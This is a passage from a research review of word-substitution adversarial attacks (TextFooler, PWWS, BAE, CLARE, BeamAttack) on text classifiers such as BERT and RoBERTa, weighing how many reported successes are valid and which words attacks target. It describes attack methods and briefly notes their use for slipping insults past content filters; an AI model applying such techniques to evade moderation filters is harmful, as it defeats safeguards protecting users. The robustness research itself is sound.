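For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an example with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6% with two changed words and about 1.4% with three.

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, and argue that the true share of valid texts is probably even lower than the formula's estimate, because readers become less forgiving as doubtful changes accumulate. But the share could also be higher, because good substitutions may cluster in texts whose words have good synonyms. If all of TextFooler's good substitutions fell in the same texts, the valid share could be closer to 24%.

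TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News item, and one bad substitution is enough for the example to count as invalid, even if the topic is still obvious. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that BERT's new label was correct in 96% to 99% of cases.

### How far success falls under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues also built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler that uses the same greedy search. They raised the minimum similarity between a word's vector and its replacement's from 0.5 in the version they ran to 0.9, and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. They also used LanguageTool to reject changes that introduced new grammatical errors. They chose the two thresholds by finding where crowdworkers, on average, began to agree that the text kept its meaning.

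| Dataset | TextFooler's success against BERT | TFAdjusted's success | Meaning rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |

Most of the fall in attack success comes from the rule on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed that rule alone, success on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence rule and 11.6% without the grammar check. With all the rules in place, replacing greedy search with the genetic attack's search raised success only to 12.0% and took over 160 times as many queries. This suggests that greedy search fails on most of the reviews because they have no adversarial version within those rules.

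The version of TextFooler that Hauser and colleagues ran compared each new sentence with the previous altered version, so the text could drift from the original, as Jin and colleagues' pseudocode would allow. When they made it compare with the original every time, without changing its thresholds, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With minimum similarity scores of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 7.5% and 11.1%.

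The other three attacks had no rule on word similarity. Adding one, with a minimum of only 0.5, reduced their success rates on AG News from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS, from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack and from 14.3% to 0.3% for BAE.

These drops overstate how many of the original successes were invalid, because the thresholds reject good substitutions along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues note that the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 exclude many substitutions that their workers accepted. Shorter candidate lists also lower success on their own.

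Some attacks still succeed under the strict rules. In one of TFAdjusted's examples, a review begins "Skip the film" and recommends buying the soundtrack instead. Changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's label. The advice is just as negative as before, so the new label is wrong. Hauser and colleagues argue that researchers would learn more from a 10% to 20% success rate with valid examples than from 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

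### How many substitutions are synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee looked for the source of the bad substitutions. They analysed 26,600 substitutions from 4,140 AG News examples in which PWWS had fooled a BERT classifier. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS draws on the synonyms of every sense. For each substitution, they used software to identify the sense of the original word and checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense.

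Only 20.2% of the replacement words were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. In "I highly recommend it", for instance, "commend" fits the sense of "recommend" but "urge" doesn't. In one real example, the attack changed a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood to say he had analysed the politician's "lineage". In another, it changed "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides".

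The other sources of words did worse by this measure. Of the 30 candidates that counter-fitted vectors produced for each word, on average 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. For BERT's guesses at a blanked-out word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36, and the guesses included an occasional antonym. About 27 to 29 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word.

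WordNet is an imperfect standard. The software may pick the wrong sense, and the senses can be so close that a replacement from the wrong one still reads acceptably. WordNet also leaves out many words that would work as replacements in a particular sentence. Chiang and Lee treat a WordNet match as a minimum requirement and concede that even a synonym in the right sense may not fit the context. They did not ask people to judge the replacements in the large "other" group.

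Chiang and Lee's tests of the usual checks are more worrying, because those checks are supposed to remove bad candidates. Similarity between word vectors separated antonyms from right-sense synonyms almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.63 at separating wrong-sense synonyms from right-sense ones. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave sentences with antonyms about the same similarity to the original as sentences with true synonyms. Even after they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed around 0.80 or higher.

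LanguageTool also missed most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form in 1,039 grammatical news items, and the tool reported 0.97 errors per item. TFAdjusted's examples may therefore be ungrammatical even though LanguageTool found no new errors in them.

Different forms of a word tend to have more similar vectors than its synonyms do, so a high similarity threshold steers the attack towards changes like "film" to "films", and the grammar check lets many of the ungrammatical ones through. Someone studying TFAdjusted's successes might conclude that BERT is especially sensitive to inflection, when TFAdjusted's strict rules had allowed few other changes.

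### Whether readers still choose the original label

To check whether the classifier was wrong about altered reviews, Dyrmishi and colleagues had 378 participants each label five altered and five original reviews as positive or negative, without seeing the two versions side by side. The altered reviews, up to 50 words long, came from nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants also said whether each text seemed human-written or computer-altered.

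| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks lowered their accuracy by about 17 points overall. To cause that drop, roughly 22% of the altered texts would need damaging edits if those edits reversed the sentiment, or about 44% if they left readers guessing. The three-point drop on TextFooler's reviews was not statistically significant, but readers did little better than chance on reviews altered by BAE and CLARE.

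BAE and CLARE, which choose replacement words with a language model, produced texts that aroused less suspicion than those from TextFooler or PWWS, which use synonym lists. However, the texts from BAE and CLARE lost the correct label more often. BERT-Attack, which leaves the original word visible to its language model, fell in between on labels. This pattern fits the tendency of synonym lists to produce awkward wording and of language models to change the meaning.

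Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across perturbation rates (the share of words changed) of up to 40%, so their sample probably contains a higher proportion of heavily edited texts than the attacks normally produce. They found no link between the perturbation rate and whether readers chose the original label, although heavier editing made readers more suspicious of the texts.

Another of their conclusions may be backwards. They report that readers suspected only 44.6% of the altered texts they thought contained grammatical errors, but 73.0% of those they thought contained none. However, the questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules. If "yes" in the results means that it does, readers were more suspicious of the texts they thought had errors. That would also explain why readers seemed to report fewer errors as more words changed, while LanguageTool found more.

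Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether people could write better adversarial examples than algorithms. They gave 43 crowdworkers full IMDB reviews and let them replace words one at a time, showing them RoBERTa's score after each change. In a practice round without constraints, the workers fooled RoBERTa on 86% of the reviews. When they had to preserve the meaning and grammar, the success rate fell to 48.8%. The researchers ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews and had a separate group rate the sentiment of every result.

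| Attacker | Reviews flipped | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | About 28% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | About 33% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | About 92% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | About 35% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |

The last column is the product of the other two and is probably a little high, because Mozes and colleagues left out texts that readers rated exactly neutral. People can write valid word-substitution examples, but it isn't easy. More than 40% of their successful attacks changed the sentiment, though they had been told to preserve it, and their valid examples were not rated significantly more natural than the machines'.

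BAE and PSO both kept the sentiment far more often here than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, possibly because of text length. In one IMDB review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the phrase. Readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so clearly negative. RoBERTa classified it as positive, which was a real error even though the text's meaning had partly changed.

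### Whether an attacker needs fluent text

A yes-or-no judgement of whether a text looks altered hides large differences between examples. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, show this with votes from Morris and colleagues' survey. Seven of ten judges thought a review that called a film "restrained by its predictable conspiring" had been altered, while one thought so of the original ("hampered by its predictable plot"). For another review, the judges split evenly on both versions. Tonni and colleagues therefore collected graded ratings for four attacks, including TextFooler, BAE and the genetic attack, and trained a model to predict the ratings. In a small experiment, they used the model's scores to make the attacks produce less suspicious texts.

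But some attackers may not care how the text looks. Tonni and colleagues cite a 2022 argument that someone trying to get an insult past a content filter only needs readers to understand the insult. They reply that other uses, such as fake reviews, depend on readers finding the text plausible. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise conclude that the right criteria depend on the attacker's aim.

Under the 2022 argument, clumsy grammar and suspicious wording are acceptable in an attack, but changing the text's true label is not, since an attacker gains nothing from an insult that is no longer insulting. The argument therefore weakens the case against TextFooler, whose texts are often clumsy but usually keep their sentiment, much more than the case against BAE and CLARE on short reviews.

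### How much of the reported success survives

These are shares of the successful attacks in each study, except where the table says otherwise.

| Study | Attack and victim | Test | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler on BERT | Much stricter similarity rules and a grammar check | 16% on IMDB, 12% on MR, 6% on Yelp |
| Hauser and colleagues | TextFooler on BERT | Same thresholds, always compared with the original | 29% on AG News, 54% on Yelp |
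| Hauser and colleagues | Four attacks on BERT | Every substitution keeps the meaning, estimated from ratings | 1% to 4% |
| Chiang and Lee | PWWS on BERT | Replacement is a synonym in the right sense | 20% of substitutions |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Nine attacks on DistilBERT | Readers choose the original label | 55% to 88%, depending on the attack |
| Mozes and colleagues | Four attacks on RoBERTa | Readers still see the original sentiment | 82% to 93% |

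The figures range from 1% to 93% mostly because the tests measure different things. The last two rows come closest to measuring whether the classifier made a mistake, and they suggest that most of TextFooler's successes on reviews are real errors. The first three rows better indicate how often an attack would succeed with text that a careful writer might have produced.

None of the teams in the table asked readers to label altered news items, which probably keep their correct label more often, or collected ratings of texts that had fooled WordCNN. TextFooler changes fewer words to fool WordCNN than to fool BERT, so those texts may stay closer to their originals. If they do, stricter rules would lower attack success less on WordCNN than on BERT, and BERT's advantage would be larger on valid examples than in the usual success rates.

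## Which words matter: importance, part of speech and sentiment

Jin and colleagues showed that TextFooler flips BERT's labels far more often when it ranks words by importance than when it changes the same share of words at random. But TextFooler measures importance on the classifier it is attacking, so the result only confirms that the words a classifier relies on make good targets. Several researchers have looked for what these words have in common, mostly in their part of speech and sentiment.

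### Ranked words against random words

Jin and colleagues ran the same comparison on the sentence-pair task SNLI. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) did something similar in *TEXTBUGGER* with a CNN of Kim's design. Their attack ranks words by the gradient of the correct label's score. It then tries five edits on each word (four small misspellings and a swap for a word with a similar vector) and keeps the edit that lowers the score most.

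| Victim and dataset | Success with random words | Success with ranked words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 21% | 87% |
| BERT, AG News | 14% | 87% |
| BERT, SNLI | 34% | 96% |
| CNN, MR | 1.5% | 85.1% |
| CNN, IMDB | 1.3% | 90.5% |

The first three rows come from Jin and colleagues, and the last two from Li, Ji and colleagues. On IMDB, changing a random 10% of the words, about 22 per review, had almost no effect on the CNN, while TextBugger fooled it nine times out of ten by changing about nine words per review.

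In the random column, BERT seems easier to fool than a CNN, which contradicts most other evidence. This is probably because the two random attacks differ. Jin and colleagues picked the words at random but still looked for the most damaging synonym for each. Li, Ji and colleagues say only that their random attack selects 10% of the words to modify, so it probably didn't search for the most damaging edit. If so, the gap between 1.5% and 85.1% reflects the choice of edit as well as the choice of word, and Jin and colleagues' rows are the better measure of what ranking words by importance adds.

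If the label of every MR review depended on one word, changing 16.7% of the words at random would hit that word 16.7% of the time, which is not far below the 21% of labels that the random attack flipped. On AG News the random attack changed 22% of the words but flipped only 14% of the labels, as one would expect if several words in a news item indicate the same topic. On SNLI it changed 18.5% of the words and flipped 34% of the labels, so these short sentences probably contain more than one word that can change the answer. This calculation is rough because it ignores stop words, which TextFooler never replaces, so the real chance of hitting a given content word is somewhat higher.

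These comparisons hold the number of changed words roughly fixed. With no limit on changes, an attack would eventually reach the important words whatever order it followed, so the main benefit of ranking words is that the attack needs fewer changes.

Ranking words by importance more carefully doesn't seem to help attacks much. The 2025 study *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* compared the usual score, which comes from masking one word at a time, with LIME, which runs the victim classifier on hundreds of copies of the text with different words altered and fits a simple linear model to the results. In preliminary tests on 10 to 50 texts for each pairing of task and victim, LIME did better in only three of fifteen pairings. The samples were small and the researchers were changing other settings at the same time, but a large benefit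 would probably have appeared in more pairings.

Marzban, Thomas and Crick (2021), in *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus*, went the other way and gave each word one fixed rank for a whole dataset. They trained a CNN of their own and scored each word in its vocabulary by

importance(w) = Σ |wᵢ · Filter(f, s, i)|

where the sum runs over every filter f, every slot s in the filter and every number i in the word's vector. The attack then swapped two letters in each of the 10, 20 or 40 highest-ranked words of a text, which turned them into words the victim didn't know. For comparison, they ran WordBug, which scores the words of each text separately with another neural network.

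On IMDB the two attacks lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, differing by less than one percentage point on average. On a set of Stack Overflow programming questions with 20 possible tags, the fixed ranking lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more. A fixed ranking ignores the sentence around a word, so its success suggests that much of the effect of such attacks depends on which words they target, whatever the context. But neither ranking used the victim model's own scores. Marzban and colleagues also removed all stop words before training, so the study could not test how well targeting function words would have worked.

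Their formula is also a crude measure of importance, though it can apparently still find useful words. It adds up the products' absolute values, so a word whose products with a filter are +2 and −2 scores 4, although the filter's response to it is 2 − 2 = 0.

When Marzban and colleagues applied the ranking learned from IMDB to Stack Overflow, it did worse than picking words at random. Words that matter in film reviews are presumably often irrelevant in programming questions, so the ranking led the attack away from the useful words. Importance therefore depends on the task, which undermines any claim that one kind of word matters everywhere.

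### When one word is enough

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that many successful attacks on BERT change only one word. The table gives each attack's success rate and, in brackets, the share of its successes that changed a single word.

| Attack | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% (17.0%) | 72.4% (49.2%) |
| BAE | 19.3% (35.8%) | 41.3% (66.6%) |
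| CLARE | 84.4% (38.6%) | 90.0% (66.2%) |

Multiplying the two figures shows that TextFooler changed the classifier's prediction for about 36% of the film reviews and 11% of the news items by replacing one word. For CLARE, which can also insert and merge words, the shares are about 60% and 33%.

To find out which words are capable of this, Xu and colleagues defined the flip capability κ of a word w:

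κ(w) = (correctly classified texts that w can flip) / (all correctly classified texts)

A word w can flip a text if there is at least one position where replacing the existing word with w changes the label. Xu and colleagues computed κ, the share of texts a word can flip, exactly for BERT's whole vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. This took 115 hours on one graphics processor for MR and 197 for AG News. They defined the classifier's robustness ρ as 1 minus the average κ, which was 83.8% on MR and 90.9% on AG News. An average word can therefore flip about 16% of film reviews and 9% of news items.

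Almost any word can flip the label of some texts when it replaces another word. On MR, 95% of the words in the vocabulary can each flip at least 12.4% of the reviews, and on AG News the figure is 6.5%. This is probably because the replacement also removes the original word. If a review's label depends on "superb", replacing that word with "table" may flip it simply because "superb" is gone. For most of the vocabulary, then, which word is removed seems to matter more than which word replaces it.

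The top 0.1% of words, about 30, can flip up to 49.4% of the reviews and 38.7% of the news items. These shares are too large to be caused only by the loss of the old word. Xu and colleagues give the example of "online", which repeatedly led BERT to classify business news as technology news. The word is a content feature because BERT associates it with a topic, and it works much like the strings of class-specific words that fooled the CNN on Yelp and AG News.

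κ doesn't require the altered text to keep its meaning. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" counts as a flip, although the new label would be correct. To get more plausible examples, Xu and colleagues built an attack that tries only the 50 words with the highest κ, in every position of the text, and chooses among the successful versions by similarity and fluency. It flipped 93.5% of BERT's correct labels on MR and 82.7% on AG News with one word each, so it did slightly better than CLARE on film reviews and slightly worse on news.

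The 82.7% is surprising because news items resist most attacks. TextFooler can only replace a topic word with a near-synonym, which weakens the evidence for the correct topic a little, while this attack can add a word that points to a different topic. Its similarity test is also easy to pass. Xu and colleagues required a Universal Sentence Encoder score above 0.8, and Chiang and Lee found that sentences still averaged about 0.8 after as many as ten random replacements.

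Readers' judgements are therefore the more important check. Annotators found that the single-word examples kept the original label in 93% of cases on MR and 87% on AG News, compared with 69% and 80% for TextFooler and 83% and 82% for CLARE. When Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers labelled film reviews without seeing the originals, TextFooler scored higher than CLARE, at 86% against 55%, so these percentages depend heavily on how researchers sample the texts and question the readers.

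Xu and colleagues also retrained BERT on texts with single-word changes. Their attack's success rate fell from 82.7% to 33.7% on AG News and from 93.5% to 61.8% on MR, while accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed. In 20 of 24 tests on BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, the retraining also lowered the success of TextFooler, BAE or CLARE, which can change several words. These attacks seem to rely partly on the same weakness to single-word changes.

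### Nouns and verbs

Samadi and Sullivan's random-deletion experiment is the most direct attempt to determine which parts of speech matter. The deletions succeeded on 12,873 of 99,000 altered IMDB reviews, or 13%. Of the ten parts of speech they counted, nouns and verbs ranked highest, followed by pronouns and adjectives.

| Part of speech | Successful copies that had lost at least one | Share of a review's words that would give this figure by chance |
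|---|---|---|
| Noun | 81.7% | 15.6% |
| Verb | 77.5% | 13.9% |
| Pronoun | 68.8% | 11.0% |
| Adjective | 68.4% | 10.9% |

The last column extends the earlier chance calculation to pronouns and adjectives. If a fifth of the words in a film review are nouns, ten random deletions include at least one noun 89% of the time, so the 81.7% rate among successful attacks would be below chance.

The result for pronouns is another reason to doubt that these percentages measure how much the CNN relied on each kind of word. If they did, pronouns such as "it" and "he" would matter as much as adjectives such as "superb" and "dreadful", which would be odd for a sentiment classifier. Samadi and Sullivan left pronouns out of their later experiments because nouns and pronouns have similar uses.

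Samadi and Sullivan report that the other six parts of speech, including determiners and prepositions, had notably less impact, which suggests that something more than frequency is involved. Determiners and prepositions are very common in English. In the one review they print, "the" makes up 11 of the 114 words, about as many as all the adjectives together. If frequency explained everything, successful attacks should have removed determiners about as often as adjectives. The CNN may therefore really depend less on words like "the" and "of", which would be unsurprising, but that wouldn't show that nouns matter more than adjectives or verbs.

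The 13% success rate is also high for random edits. TextBugger's random baseline changed about twice as many words on IMDB and flipped 1.3%. Part of the difference may come from how Samadi and Sullivan counted successes. Their printed pseudocode counts a success whenever the CNN labels a negative review positive after the deletions, even if it had already labelled it positive before them. The CNN was 97% accurate, so if they applied this rule to the random test, up to about 3,000 of the 12,873 successes could be errors the CNN was already making.

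### Deleting only nouns, verbs and adjectives

For their main attack, Samadi and Sullivan replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with a placeholder token. They first made many altered copies of reviews and recorded which ones fooled the CNN. They used these results to train a second neural network to predict, from a review and an altered copy, whether the copy will fool the CNN. They then made 100 altered copies of each of 100 new reviews and kept the 100 copies with the highest predicted chance of success. The table gives the CNN's accuracy in per cent on those 100 copies when the attack could replace words from all three classes.

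| Words removed | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 91 | 92 |
| 1% | 54 | 85 | 81 |
| 5% | 73 | 70 | 55 |
| 10% | 62 | 58 | 18 |
| 15% | 61 | 43 | 15 |

On Amazon and Yelp, accuracy fell steadily as the attack removed more words. On IMDB, removing 1% of the words reduced accuracy more than removing 15%. Samadi and Sullivan also tried each part of speech alone and in pairs on IMDB, and several of those results rose and fell just as irregularly. They conclude that a few particular words matter more than the number of words removed.

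That may be right, but the way they chose the copies could produce the same pattern. The 100 best copies could all come from a few borderline reviews, which might flip whatever the attack removed. Each figure in the table would then depend on a handful of reviews, and the 19-point swing between 1% and 5% could be chance. These accuracies are also not comparable with the after-attack accuracies of TextFooler and similar attacks, which count every test text once.

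It isn't clear how many words the attack removed either. Samadi and Sullivan describe the percentages as shares of the nouns, verbs and adjectives, but their formula uses the length of the whole review. Under both rules, the 1% setting should remove one or two words from the review they print, yet they report that it removed four nouns. They list this as a successful attack on nouns alone, alongside attacks that succeeded by removing only one adjective or one verb.

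Samadi and Sullivan ran no control that removed other kinds of words. They studied only a CNN and left attention-based classifiers such as BERT for future work. Replacing words with a placeholder can also remove the opinion from a review. On Yelp, a network that learns to delete words like "terrible" from complaints might well reduce the CNN's accuracy to 15%, but some of the remaining texts would no longer be clear complaints. Samadi and Sullivan do not report checking this with human readers.

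### Whether attacks change the part of speech

BeamAttack is useful here because it has no part-of-speech rule. It replaces words with RoBERTa's guesses for a masked word and can also delete words. The 2025 study ran it on five misinformation benchmarks against three victim models, one of them BERT, and analysed 6,503 successful examples. To see whether the edits disturbed the syntax, the researchers used an automatic tagger to label every word before and after the change in 2,130 examples with a single substitution.

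In 43.8% of these examples no part-of-speech tag changed, and in another 40.0% exactly one did. The remaining 16% had two or more changes, because a tagger also uses the surrounding words, so one odd word can alter its neighbours' tags. Propaganda passages from news articles kept all their tags most often (58%), while rumour threads from Twitter had more changes, perhaps because of their links, user names and irregular formatting.

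Where exactly one part-of-speech tag changed, the changes ran about equally in both directions, with common nouns becoming proper nouns about as often as the reverse. If the victim models were generally weak against one class, such as names, changes towards it might be more common. The even pattern looks more like the result of swaps between interchangeable words, or of a tagger that confuses similar classes.

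BeamAttack often succeeds without changing the sequence of parts of speech, so broken syntax of this kind can't explain those successes. It might explain the other 56%, but the analysis leaves out the many edits that BeamAttack tried without success. The analysis also doesn't count how often the attack chose nouns, verbs or adjectives.

The replacement words show a clearer pattern. BeamAttack inserted "facts" in 559 cases, "advertisement" in 488, "caps" in 301 and "nazis" in 137. The researchers suggest that "facts" makes a text look factual and "advertisement" makes it look commercial, which would push the classifier towards one label or the other. Like "online" in the news items, these words are content features that the classifier may have learned to associate with a class.

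The edits often ruined the meaning, though. In a manual evaluation of texts from the fact-checking benchmark, nearly all of them attacks on RoBERTa, judges found that 7% kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. One claim, that the band Rage Against the Machine had "stopped being together", became "stopped being pants". An edit like that can leave every part-of-speech tag unchanged, so matching tags don't guarantee a valid example.

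### Sentiment words

For a sentiment classifier, the most obvious targets are words like "great" and "awful". Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, tested whether attacks target such words, using the 170 IMDB reviews that crowdworkers and four algorithms had altered to fool RoBERTa in the 2021 study. They kept only the altered reviews whose sentiment independent readers judged unchanged, then counted how many of the replaced words, and how many of the new ones, appear in a standard list of positive and negative words.

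| Attacker | Replaced words with sentiment | New words with sentiment | Replaced words in successes / failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.9% | 20.7% | 23.7% / 22.5% |
| TextFooler | 19.8% | 14.2% | 19.8% / 18.8% |
| Genetic attack | 19.7% | 14.3% | 20.3% / 19.6% |
| BAE | 16.5% | 4.3% | 19.3% / 15.8% |
| PSO | 21.8% | 20.8% | 21.8% / no failures |

About four in five of the replaced words carried no sentiment on this list. The shares differed significantly between attackers and were highest for people, but they did not differ significantly between successful and failed attacks. The comparison of successes and failures depends mainly on people, the genetic attack and BAE, because PSO never failed and TextFooler failed on only one review.

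Mozes and colleagues don't give the share of sentiment words in the original reviews, so it is hard to know whether 20% is high. The attacks would be choosing sentiment words twice as often as chance if these made up 10% of the words an attack could replace, but only as often as chance if they made up 20%.

The genetic attack is a partial substitute for that missing figure. It chooses words by how many synonyms they have, without first measuring how much they matter to RoBERTa, while TextFooler starts with the words that matter most. The two replaced sentiment words at almost the same rate, 19.7% and 19.8%. If RoBERTa's decisions had depended mainly on the listed sentiment words, TextFooler should have replaced them more often than the genetic attack did. The comparison is imperfect because the genetic attack also selects among replacements, by keeping the altered texts that work best, and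 because words with many synonyms may be more likely to express sentiment.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the content explanation, in which attacks succeed by finding and replacing the sentiment words, but they don't rule out other content features. Words that no sentiment list includes, such as the name of a bad director, "refund" or "Oscar", can also indicate a review's sentiment, and a classifier trained on 25,000 labelled reviews can learn them.

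Every attacker's replacement words carried less sentiment than the originals. The drop was largest for BAE, which must have replaced more than 70% of the sentiment words it changed with words that aren't on the sentiment list. This fits BAE's method, which fills a gap without seeing the original word. But part of the drop may arise because the list lacks less common words. In one attack, "galling" replaced "annoying", which is just as negative.

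Some swaps reversed a word's sentiment. People changed "best" to "worst" and "bad" to "great", TextFooler changed "worst" to "greatest", and PSO changed "amazing" to "terrible". Readers still saw the original sentiment in these long reviews, but in a one-sentence MR review the same swap would usually change the correct label.

When people wrote the attacks, their replacement words were farther from the originals in successful attacks than in failed ones. Mozes and colleagues measured the distance between counter-fitted word vectors, where 0 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The average distance was 0.52 in people's successful attacks and 0.44 in their failed ones. The genetic attack averaged 0.44 in both cases, and BAE averaged 0.70 in successes and 0.69 in failures. People may therefore have succeeded partly because they used poorer synonyms, even though the reviews as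 a whole kept their sentiment.

### How people choose words, and where in the text

In the 2021 study, people needed about 11 queries per successful example, while PSO needed about 140,000, so Mozes and colleagues wanted to know how people managed with so few. The crowdworkers had help from software that highlighted words according to how much RoBERTa's confidence would change without them, the same kind of importance score that TextFooler and BAE use.

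The workers did not tend to replace the most important words first. The correlation between a word's importance and how early a worker replaced it was only −0.05. Workers who replaced more important words succeeded more often, but the correlation was modest at 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in success. Ranking words by importance made a much larger difference to TextFooler, perhaps because TextFooler can test dozens of candidates for each important word, while a person who sees a word highlighted still has to think of a good replacement.

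Mozes and colleagues also looked at a structural feature, the position of the changed words. People, TextFooler and PSO changed words more often near the beginning and end of a review, while BAE and the genetic attack spread their changes evenly. Reviewers often give their verdict in the first or last sentences, so an attack that targets influential words could change more words there even if position itself doesn't matter. Mozes and colleagues suggest that people changed these parts more often because readers pay more attention to them.

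TextFooler and BAE both rank words by importance, so something else must explain the difference between them. One possible explanation is that BAE failed on more than half of the reviews. A failed attack goes through its whole ranking and changes words throughout the text. TextFooler nearly always succeeded, so it could stop after changing the most important words.

RoBERTa's confidence in the correct label changed by similar amounts whether workers replaced a word at the beginning, middle or end of the review. The number of words a worker had already replaced mattered more. The first few replacements moved the confidence most, and after about the sixth the average effect was much smaller.

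## Rare words and rare word sequences

A classifier learns how a word relates to the label from the training texts that contain it. If a word occurs only twice in 25,000 reviews, training hardly adjusts the classifier's response to it, so that response may be close to arbitrary. Word-substitution attacks might therefore succeed by introducing words and phrases that the classifier rarely saw in training. This would explain why replacing "perfect" with "spotless" can work even though both words are positive. It also fits Jacovi and colleagues' finding that a CNN filter's scores stay close to random for words that rarely appear next to other high-scoring words.

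### Replaced words and their substitutes

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared how often replaced words and their substitutes occur in the victim's training data, using the natural logarithm of each word's count. They attacked RoBERTa, a CNN and a recurrent network on 2,000 IMDB reviews and the 1,821 test texts of SST-2. They used the genetic attack, PWWS and two simple baselines. One baseline replaces random words with random WordNet synonyms. The other also picks words at random but chooses the synonym that most damages the victim's prediction.

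The table gives the average log frequency of the replaced words and of their substitutes. The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

| Victim | Attack | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Random synonym | 7.6 → 3.4 (1.6) | 5.4 → 2.1 (1.4) |
| RoBERTa | Most damaging synonym | 7.6 → 3.6 (1.5) | 5.4 → 2.1 (1.3) |
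| RoBERTa | Genetic attack | 6.5 → 3.7 (1.3) | 4.4 → 1.9 (1.2) |
| RoBERTa | PWWS | 6.9 → 4.4 (1.0) | 4.8 → 2.9 (0.9) |
| CNN | Random synonym | 7.6 → 3.5 (1.6) | 5.4 → 2.0 (1.4) |
| CNN | Most damaging synonym | 7.6 → 3.3 (1.6) | 5.4 → 2.4 (1.3) |
| CNN | Genetic attack | 6.3 → 3.5 (1.3) | 4.3 → 2.2 (1.2) |
| CNN | PWWS | 6.7 → 4.0 (1.1) | 4.8 → 2.8 (1.0) |

PWWS typically replaced a word that occurs about 1,000 times in the IMDB training reviews (log frequency 6.9) with one that occurs about 80 times (4.4). Part of this drop in frequency comes from substitutes that never occur in training. Excluding them reduces the effect for PWWS against RoBERTa from 0.9 to 0.4 on SST-2, but only from 1.0 to 0.9 on IMDB.

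### Why random synonyms are rarer too

The random synonyms lowered word frequency more than either real attack did, but they had little effect on accuracy. RoBERTa still classified 87.3% of the IMDB reviews correctly after random replacement, compared with 41.0% after PWWS. Mozes and colleagues treated random replacement only as a weak attack, but it also provides a base rate, which is evidence against the simple hypothesis that lowering word frequency is enough to make an attack succeed.

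Random synonyms are rarer because a text contains common words far more often than rare ones, while a thesaurus lists each word once. Suppose four synonyms occur 900, 60, 30 and 10 times in a collection of texts. If we pick one of these 1,000 occurrences at random and replace it with one of the other three synonyms, also at random, the chance that the new word is rarer is

0.90 × 1 + 0.06 × 2/3 + 0.03 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.95

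So 95% of such replacements lower the word's frequency even when no classifier is involved. An attack that picked synonyms at random would show the same pattern.

The two baselines give a better test, because they pick the words to replace in the same way, use the same thesaurus and differ only in how they choose a synonym. If rare synonyms did the damage, the baseline that looks for the most damaging synonym should choose rarer words. Against RoBERTa, its substitutes were as rare as random ones on SST-2 and slightly more common on IMDB, yet it reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB to 41.5%, almost the same as PWWS did.

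There is some evidence that rare substitutes do more damage to the CNN. Among substitutes that occur in the training data, the most damaging had an average log frequency of 3.9 on IMDB, compared with 4.4 for random ones. On SST-2 the averages were 3.5 and 3.8. These gaps are small next to the overall drop, but they suggest that rarity affects a CNN somewhat more than a large pre-trained model. A word that is rare in film reviews may still have occurred often in RoBERTa's pre-training data.

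### Failed attacks and common substitutes

In 2022, Mozes and colleagues analyzed the 170 IMDB reviews that people and algorithms had altered, measuring the fall in log frequency separately for attempts that fooled RoBERTa and attempts that didn't.

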